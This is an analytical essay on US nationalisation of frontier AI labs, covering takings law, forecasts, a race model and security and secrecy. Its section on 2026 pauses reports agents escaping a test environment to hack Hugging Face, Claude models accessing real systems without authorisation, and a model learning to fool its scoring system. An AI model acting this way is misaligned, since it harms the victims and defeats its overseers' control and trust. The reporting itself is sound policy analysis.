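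The government could try to take something smaller, such as a copy of the model weights. This would probably require payment too, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. But nobody knows how a court would price a copy when the company keeps the original. xAI has made a related argument in challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Lawfare reported that a federal court refused in March to block the law because xAI had not shown that high-level disclosures threatened any secret. The company appealed. Weights are far more sensitive than a summary of training data, so the ruling gives a government little reassurance about taking them.

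A government may be able to get most of the effect of a takeover without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the president's power over scarce supplies could let a government project monopolise the computing power needed for frontier models. Private companies would keep their shares, offices and staff but could no longer train such models. The law is unsettled on whether the government would then owe them compensation. Courts are reluctant to treat regulation as a taking, and there are few precedents because companies that fought earlier national security bans mostly relied on free speech or due process instead.

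### Asking for shares

The easiest way for a government to acquire part of a company is with the company's consent. Since the start of Trump's second term, the US government has announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, at a total cost of around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The Intel stake, which cost $8.9 billion, had risen in value to roughly $41 billion.

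Almost no statute says the government may demand shares in return for a grant, contract or permit, so officials rely on broad wording that does not forbid it. According to Lawfare, this works mainly because a company that has formally agreed is unlikely to sue, even if it agreed under duress. If the administration routinely demanded shares in return for contracts and licences, some company would eventually sue.

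Trump began talking about stakes in AI companies in June, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By early July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At the March valuation, OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes this as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. In October, Anthropic instead committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", subject to shareholder approval. The company would own the fund, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*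 (2026), so the state would gain neither shares nor votes.

A 5% stake does very little for safety unless it comes with a golden share. The stake could even do some harm, because a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would lose money by holding it back.

### What a state would hold after a hostile seizure

Truman's seizure of the steel mills was easy to carry out while it lasted. Sawyer asked the steel companies' presidents to keep running the mills, and the furnaces worked the same way under government control. An AI company depends much more on knowledge that nobody has written down.

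The fullest account of this problem is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. In it, jhallard argues that there is no settled recipe for a frontier model. Researchers choose settings partly by feel, some experiments succeed for reasons nobody understands, and a handful of people can determine whether a lab leads or falls behind. Those people can easily leave, because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements and many senior researchers are already rich. Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up.

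jhallard then imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it stops refusing military requests. The staff comply, but they stop working late and document everything defensively, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Others have to take over systems they don't understand well. Investors grow nervous, the company struggles to pay for its computing contracts, and the government guarantees its debts in exchange for board seats. It ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

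This is a thought experiment, and the evidence for it is mixed. A group of researchers founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI over safety, so it is plausible that such people will give up money for their beliefs. Meta's experience suggests that money can't quickly assemble a good team, but it doesn't show that a good team falls apart under a new owner. The claim that political risk would cut off a company's funding looks weaker than it did. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March and the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June, yet it raised more than $107 billion in November. However, the government has not forced it to retrain a model.

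Immediately after seizing a company, the state would have its weights, code, training data and records of past experiments, along with its contracts for computing power, much of which other companies supply. It could use the existing model straight away, and for some military purposes an older model is good enough. But jhallard expects a model to fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months. To build the next one, the state would need researchers, and the Thirteenth Amendment prevents it from forcing them to work. It might also lose people who wanted to stay, because military control could exclude foreign nationals, who make up a substantial part of the leading labs' staff.

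The state could keep the rest by banning frontier research elsewhere or controlling the chips, so that they had nowhere better to go. Or it could wait until models do much of the research themselves, when losing a few dozen people would matter less. The second possibility is worrying because, if jhallard is right that alignment researchers leave first, the state would be left with a very capable model and fewer people who understand how the company trained its behaviour. The threat to resign, one of the few kinds of influence safety staff have, would also weaken just as the models became more dangerous.

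Staff might not oppose every takeover. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees might cooperate with a government that wanted to stop a training run, but resign if it wanted to remove a model's safeguards.

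### A forecast from 2025

The most careful attempt to put numbers on these possibilities is a 2025 workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. The experts included people who had worked for the Pentagon, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

The organisers used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants first made private estimates and wrote down their reasons. They then saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, argued, and made final estimates, which the organisers averaged. Participants did not have to agree, which is the main difference from the older Delphi method.

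Participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first "AIR-10". The organisers used this name for an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms and designs. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which was which. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build the first such system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

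The average of the participants' central estimates was 34%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Each participant's interval was meant to contain the answer that a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information would give. The participants divided the 34% among five scenarios:

| Scenario | What it means | Average estimate |
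|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% |
| Single contractor | One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government lab | One government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalised company | A private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one private company to build it | 3% |

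The two openly coercive scenarios make up only 7 of the 34 points. Participants thought the public and lobbyists would oppose nationalisation, and one expected employees to resign in protest. But the definitions leave some coercion out of these two scenarios. A company that signs a contract because it fears something worse counts as a voluntary contractor. A government takeover before the final project began would count as a government lab, and one after training had finished would not count at all. Two participants thought a takeover after training was more likely than one during it. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the government ever nationalises an AI company.

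These numbers are uncertain. The group had only eleven people, and the discussion barely changed their minds, so the average mostly reflects who accepted the invitation. The historical data gave a higher estimate. The organisers had sorted 35 American innovations into five groups, and the share led by the government ranged from 23% for past AI developments to 78% for megaprojects. Weighting the groups equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10. The forecast on Metaculus at the time was 13%, for a related question about "transformative AI".

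Workshop participants had regarded coercion as outside the political mainstream, but in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, a senator proposed taking half of the industry's stock, and the president discussed taking shares. These events make the outcomes in the last two rows of the table seem less unlikely. However, the companies have become far more expensive to take over. Progress has also been fast, and four participants had argued that a slow-moving government might not organise a project before AIR-10 arrived.

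Under the workshop's definition, a state project could also come about without a takeover. The power to block training, which Amodei wants Congress to grant, would not meet the definition alone, because the government would not acquire the model. A law that only required companies to hand over copies of powerful models would not meet it either, but the two together might. The events of 2026 raise the odds of such piecemeal control more than the odds of a seizure.

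### The argument over nationalisation

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman makes the most uncompromising case for a takeover. He calls the ownership of AI "a sovereignty question" and cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. If the people building a technology believe that, it is reasonable to ask why they and their shareholders should decide whether to continue. Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. After readers mistook his proposal for a bailout, one pointed out that France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Ackerman rejected that model.

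The Fifth Amendment is a serious obstacle to the confiscation Ackerman wants, but a supporter could drop that demand and keep the rest of the argument. The objection about who would end up in control is harder to answer. The Volokh Conspiracy warns progressives against giving the government powers they would not want their opponents to use. Ackerman himself objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, and a seizure under a defence production law could complete that process. His supporters can reply that voters can at least remove a president but have no say over who runs OpenAI.

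The case against government ownership comes mostly from people who trust markets more. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, argues that competition reveals which ideas work, while officials who own companies protect what they already have. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn took charge of it under President Carter, concluded that the industry had captured it beyond repair, and helped to abolish it. Thierer also fears for free speech, because an owner can influence a model's output. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

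The airline comparison works well for prices and service but less well for catastrophic risk. Passengers who dislike an airline can choose another, but nobody can opt out of an AI system that escapes human control, so competition gives companies too little reason to prevent such an escape. Even Amodei and Altman want limits on the whole industry. This undercuts Thierer's confidence in competition, but it doesn't justify state ownership, since general regulation might deal with the same problem if Congress passed it.

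*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes, more narrowly, that if the companies fail financially, the government should turn their research divisions into national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities. Waiting for failure removes most of the legal and financial difficulty, since shares in a bankrupt company are worth little and the owners may have no better offer. In 2008, the insurer AIG gave up nearly 80% of its equity for a rescue loan. A judge later ruled that the government had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because the company would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court then threw out their claim.

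The obvious objection to the proposal is that the market has not rejected these companies. Three months after Schneier and Sanders published their article, investors paid for the largest or second-largest share sale in history, depending on how SpaceX's is counted. That could change, since investors still worry about an AI bubble and Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. But even after a crash, the new laboratories would lose many of the people they were meant to save, because Schneier and Sanders want to bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who is dissatisfied leave. The government could avoid some of these losses by hiring a contractor to run the laboratories, as it does at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

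## Would state control slow the race to advanced AI?

A single state project would end the competition between American developers, so it could spend more time on safety. But it would still have rivals abroad, mainly in China, and a US government project might alarm them into moving faster. Both claims rest mostly on argument. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026 and found that the labs had not merged and no coalition of democracies had formed, so China has had no US state project to react to.

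### The case for merging the companies

A developer's lead over its nearest rival limits how long it can stop without losing first place. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American competitor and a year ahead of China. If it stops for three months to check a model, the American competitor overtakes it. A project that merged the American companies could stop for up to a year, because its nearest rival would be Chinese.

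This is why Aschenbrenner thinks Western labs would have to coordinate before any of them could use its lead to work on safety. In Situational Awareness, he also expects a merger to lengthen the lead, because the government would bring together the best scientists and use "every GPU we can find".

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but they think the reduction could be small. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products. A merger would weaken these incentives.

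Customers are poor judges of the worst dangers, though. They notice when an agent deletes the wrong files, but they can't tell whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it's being monitored. So commercial pressure probably does more to improve reliability than to prevent a catastrophe.

A merged project might also be slower than the companies it replaced. It would have more computing power in one place, but Forethought expects more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. A slower pace could help safety by giving researchers more time to understand each model. But if China keeps its pace, the delay would shrink the lead over China that the merger was meant to protect.

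### How China might react

If pooling worked, the United States would pull further ahead and have less reason to rush. Davidson and Hadshar point out that speeding up American development could reduce racing later, when the systems are most dangerous and a pause would be most useful. This approach fails if China speeds up by as much or more.

Forethought lists several ways China could respond. China could merge its own developers, and might do so more efficiently than the United States. It could try harder to steal the model weights. It could also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

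The atomic bomb is a rough precedent. The Soviet Union turned its small wartime nuclear programme into a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. However, Stalin was reacting to a weapon that the United States had just used on a city, and he would presumably have done the same if a private company had built it. The precedent suggests that a rival speeds up when it sees a decisive military technology, but it doesn't show that government ownership is what alarms the rival.

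Davidson and Hadshar say their best guess could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to speed up enough to compete, because centralisation would then lengthen the American lead and reduce racing.

Aschenbrenner expects rivals to attempt sabotage or even attack data centres, and sees this as a reason for the government to defend the sites. He also proposes a bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. Other countries, including non-democracies, would share the benefits of superintelligence and receive a promise that nobody would use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. This might attract small countries that could not compete anyway, but China would be giving up its only protection if the United States broke the promise.

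*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with three alternatives. Both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. In the "light-touch" scenario, private companies keep developing AI with little regulation. Under "threat of sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to interfere with rival projects. Under "off switch and halt", countries build the means to stop frontier development everywhere and eventually use it. The ratings below are the researchers' own judgements of how risky each scenario is.

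| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, moving from private companies to a national project lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer people can access the models. It raises the risk of war and leaves the risk of losing control as high as before. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and a different group would no doubt rate these risks differently. Still, they take loss of control more seriously than almost anyone, so it is notable that they don't expect a national project to reduce that risk.

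Rivals might even slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Each country would hold back because it expected the others to attack a project that got too far ahead. This requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough that governments can see each other's progress and interfere with it. A state project that succeeded in hiding its work would upset this balance, and rivals might assume it had got too far ahead.

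Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also expect racing with China to intensify, so they see little reduction in the risk of an AI takeover to offset that harm. But they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that people who give that risk more weight could reasonably reach a different answer. They are much more confident that a well-designed version of either arrangement would be better than a badly designed version of the other.

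### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

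The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the public-information version, every team knows how capable the others are. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, and we can work out where that point lies:

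1. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to make up the gap Δ by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. If it does this, it wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the second team. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

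If the leader's safety rises above Δ/*e*, the second team will take the extra risk needed to win. The leader has no reason to go below Δ/*e*, because it already wins at that level and less safety would only make a disaster more likely. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

This calculation depends only on the second team's enmity. Whatever the leader feels about its rival, it would rather win than lose, because it can always win while taking more precautions than the rival would. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their paper does not distinguish between the leader's and the rival's. Under state control, an American project run by people with no hostility to China could still cut corners because the Chinese government was desperate not to lose.

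The model also supports the argument for merging. If the teams' capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and μ is smaller than *e*, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. With fewer teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is larger. Merging five teams into two doubles the winner's average safety, but the gain disappears if the merger also doubles enmity.

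Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. It is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions, whereas a team without any such information has to choose a level of precaution that makes sense on average. Under state control, intelligence agencies would probably watch foreign projects much more closely than companies watch each other, which would bring the race closer to the case where every team knows every other team's capability.

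### A worked example

In an invented example, one American firm leads another by 0.3, and the rival's enmity is 0.4. The firms compete hard, but the loser's staff would still live in a world with working AI, under the same government, and many could get jobs with the winner. If the firms merged into a national project, pooling their resources would give it a lead of 0.4, but its rival would be a foreign government with an enmity of 0.9.

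| | Lead (Δ) | Rival's enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firm against a domestic rival | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| National project against a foreign rival | 0.4 | 0.9 | about 0.44 | about 56% |

The rival firm's choice confirms the first row. To win, it would have to cut its safety to 0.45, for an expected payoff of about 0.45. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

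The national project has a longer lead but is much less safe. To get back to 0.75, it would need a lead of 0.675, more than double the leading firm's.

One objection is that China was already in the race before the merger. The same reasoning applies to each rival separately, so the leading firm must avoid provoking the foreign government as well as its domestic competitor. If the foreign rival was 0.35 behind and already had an enmity of 0.9, the firm's safety would have been 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39, whatever its domestic rival did. The merger would raise it slightly, to 0.44.

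But if the foreign government had minded losing to a private company only as much as another company would, with an enmity of 0.4, it would have tolerated a safety level of 0.875. The domestic rival would have tolerated only 0.75, so the merger would have lowered safety from 0.75 to 0.44. In this example, the merger reduces safety only if it makes the foreign government more hostile.

Outsiders can't easily judge how hostile China's government already is. After the reports about Mythos and Chinese networks, officials in Beijing may see little difference between an American AI company and a US state project. But a company mostly wants to sell its product, and they would find it harder to dismiss a project as a business if it had a military budget and the declared purpose of beating China.

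### What the model leaves out

The example can't predict the effects of a real merger, partly because nobody can measure its quantities. The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, so a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can give up 0.3 of speed for precautions, but that lead doesn't correspond to any number of months.

The model also holds capability fixed. A real state project would change its capability by pooling chips, and its rival might respond by building more data centres, stealing the weights or sabotaging the project. The model represents China's alarm only as a greater willingness to take risks. If China also moved faster, the lead of 0.4 would shrink and the result would be worse than 0.44.

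In the model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, and only once it has finished. Real AI systems can do damage during development, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed, so a team that is far behind can also cause an accident. This strengthens the argument for having fewer projects.

The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system work in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. Both changes would make the race less dangerous. A coding agent that cheats on its tests, for example, is both a warning sign and a bad product, so a company has a selfish reason to fix it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams could agree to take more precautions than the equilibrium predicts, but they don't model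 how an agreement would work.

The model leaves out political motives, which is perhaps its most important omission for a state project. The leader in the model cares only about winning and avoiding disaster, so it always uses its whole lead on safety. A government might prefer to use its lead to get further ahead.

### Can private companies pause?

The model predicts that the leader takes almost no precautions when its lead is close to zero. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so private companies should find it very hard to pause. This claim is central to the case for a state project, and Anthropic provided some good evidence for it in February 2026.

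Anthropic had promised to stop training a model if its capabilities crossed a threshold and the company could not be sure the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy argues that pausing is a collective-action problem, because if one developer pauses while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

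An appendix to the policy retains a narrower commitment to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker. This is close to the race model's prediction that a company uses its lead to work on safety and becomes less careful when the lead runs out.

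GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections and added regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

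Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some of their training that summer, mainly reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The tasks a model practises on, and the software around them, are called environments.

| Company | What it stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face hack in July | Varied; a restricted way to run code returned "fairly quickly" |
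| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | The hack, and early evidence that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside testers | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | The same | Several weeks; some were still off on 31 August |

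OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI did not name the other four, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Later, on 7 August, the company concluded that its Astra model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing its own model because of cyber risks.

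OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI isolated risky workloads from the internet and built automated monitors that examine what a model is doing as it works. Staff are expected to stop the activity if the monitors raise the highest alarm and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large run once the new requirements were in place.

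Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, got into real computer systems. An outside tester had left the internet connected by mistake. In a separate case at UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July investigation, so news of a rival's accident made Anthropic more careful. In the race model, teams are less careful when they know more about a rival, but the model covers only knowledge of capabilities.

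The company had also slowed down before any of these incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its scoring system. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and kept them out until it had fixed them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

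So the claim that private companies cannot pause is too strong. They stopped work they considered valuable even though competitors were close behind and no law required them to stop. Anthropic did so only months after arguing that unilateral pauses could be counterproductive.

Much of the argument for state control still holds despite these pauses, which lasted weeks and covered only parts of the work. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the episode, notes that each company stopped only the parts of its process it could not trust. OpenAI's smaller training runs continued, as did most of the work of preparing finished models for sale. The dates also come from the companies themselves, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relied on Anthropic's blog post.

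The triggers also made these decisions relatively easy. A model had broken into somebody else's computers, so the companies faced angry victims, possible lawsuits and investigations, and they knew roughly what they had to fix. Both companies were dealing with similar problems at about the same time, so each risked losing less ground by stopping. Aschenbrenner's case of ambiguous alignment measurements and a three-month delay is much harder, because there would be no victim, no obvious repair and perhaps no competitor in the same position.

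Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the company's pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found no assurance that either company would take enough time before moving on. It also reported that several senior people responsible for safety had recently left OpenAI, so different people may make the next decision.

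Anthropic distinguishes between pacing development within a company, which the company can do alone, and pacing it across the industry, which needs coordination with other developers and the government. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible. Developers would not need one if they could pause for as long as necessary on their own.

### Would a government spend its lead?

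A state project would solve the coordination problem between American companies by putting one person or committee in charge. Its leaders would still have to choose to slow down, and the US government has mostly said that it wants to stay first. That was Trump's reason for not signing the draft AI order in May, and the congressional commission's reason for proposing a Manhattan Project for AGI.

The government delayed the public release of some American models in June, but the known interruptions to training in 2026 were the companies' own decisions. When OpenAI held back Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration "voluntarily".

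Forethought warns that the reason for creating a government project could make it harder to pause. If Congress has spent enormous sums to beat China, a director who asks for a three-month pause will have to explain why the country should risk its lead when it is about to win. A company's chief executive faces investors, who can at least see that a disaster would ruin their investment. The director would face politicians who had promised victory, and would have only uncertain intelligence about the foreign rival's progress.

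Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, shares the aim of keeping powerful AI away from authoritarian states that want global dominance, but argues that racing may be the wrong way to achieve it, because an uncontrolled AI is dangerous no matter who builds it. She wants a project's leaders to be able to abandon the race if they find compelling evidence that they can't build AGI safely. To do that, they would need to prepare rules for pausing and plans for negotiating with adversaries in advance.

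Governments could also try to reduce enmity directly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging rival teams. A merger that included China would remove the foreign rival that a national project leaves in place. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a collaboration between governments, but it consists mostly of unfinished work that Forethought does not plan to continue. Such a project would require far more trust than Washington and Beijing have in each other now.

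A less drastic option is to keep several American companies and require each to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. Davidson and Hadshar mention this as a way to govern multiple projects, and Amodei's proposal for a power to block training is similar. Requiring approval would stop companies from undercutting one another on safety and would probably look less like a weapons programme to China. But it would not pool the companies' computing power, so it would not lengthen the American lead, and each delay would use up some of that lead.

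## What would state secrecy do to safety research?

A developer a year ahead of China can pause for three months and keep its lead only if China does not already have its model. Most plans for a state project therefore call for much tighter security than AI companies have now. But security measures against spies also exclude outsiders who might notice problems with a model, and make it harder for people inside the project to share what they notice with each other.

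### The security case

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would steal a model's weights. They contain the results of everything expensive in AI development: the data, the chips and years of work on algorithms. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's basic design, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

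RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. Level 5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model, and supervising everyone who goes near them. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could reach this level yet. Some of the measures might take five years to develop, it thought, and achieving all of them would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

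Companies don't publish their security levels, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3.

Stolen weights give a rival the current model but not the ability to build the next one. For that it needs what Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Weights take up terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Protecting insights therefore means restricting people, as this second RAND study shows in its own five levels:

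| Level | Attackers it should stop | What a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sensitive results go only to teams that need them |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements; no personal devices |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Reviews of publications, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships |
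| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style vetting, no remote work, no one working across the top compartments, living quarters on site |

The study's experts mostly agreed that the upper levels would be costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. The study lists only one participant with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so it is a better guide to stopping spies than to what safety research would lose.

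### Inside the labs

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), two founders of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They conclude that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Lab insiders had told them earlier that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models, and that some executives shut down their own researchers' calls for better security.

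They also found problems that government ownership would not fix. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for important components, some of which an adversary could use for surveillance or sabotage. Moving that production to the United States would take years, and the country would still depend on Taiwan for chips. A state project that used today's supply chain would have the same problems, so Harris and Harris want a new data centre designed to be secure from the start.

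Some of their evidence is public, such as the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. But the claim that every lab is penetrated rests largely on anonymous interviews, and they blacked out parts of their text, so outsiders have no good way to check it. They may well be right, since these companies are obvious targets.

The security case is strong, but it supports government help more clearly than government ownership. Under a presidential memorandum of 5 June, the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA must already help companies secure their data centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could create a new target. The NSA lost control of some of its own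 hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Criminals and foreign states then used them.

A state does have knowledge and equipment that companies lack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers. Safety staff need some of this to test models properly, which means accepting some secrecy. For example, to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which details are hard to find and which are in textbooks. Threat intelligence can also show which weaknesses foreign hackers are using, so that evaluators can test for those first.

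### How classification changes the work

Classification restricts information to people who have a security clearance and need it for their job. Suppose an evaluator in a state project finds that a model hides its mistakes when there are signs that nobody will check. Classification would affect several of the steps that follow.

First, secrecy would limit who could evaluate the models. A clearance requires an investigation into a person's finances, conduct and foreign contacts, which can take many months, and the United States normally gives clearances only to citizens. The project could not ask a university specialist without a clearance to look at some strange results that afternoon. The field of safety research is already small, and the project would lose those who could not get a clearance or would not accept its restrictions.

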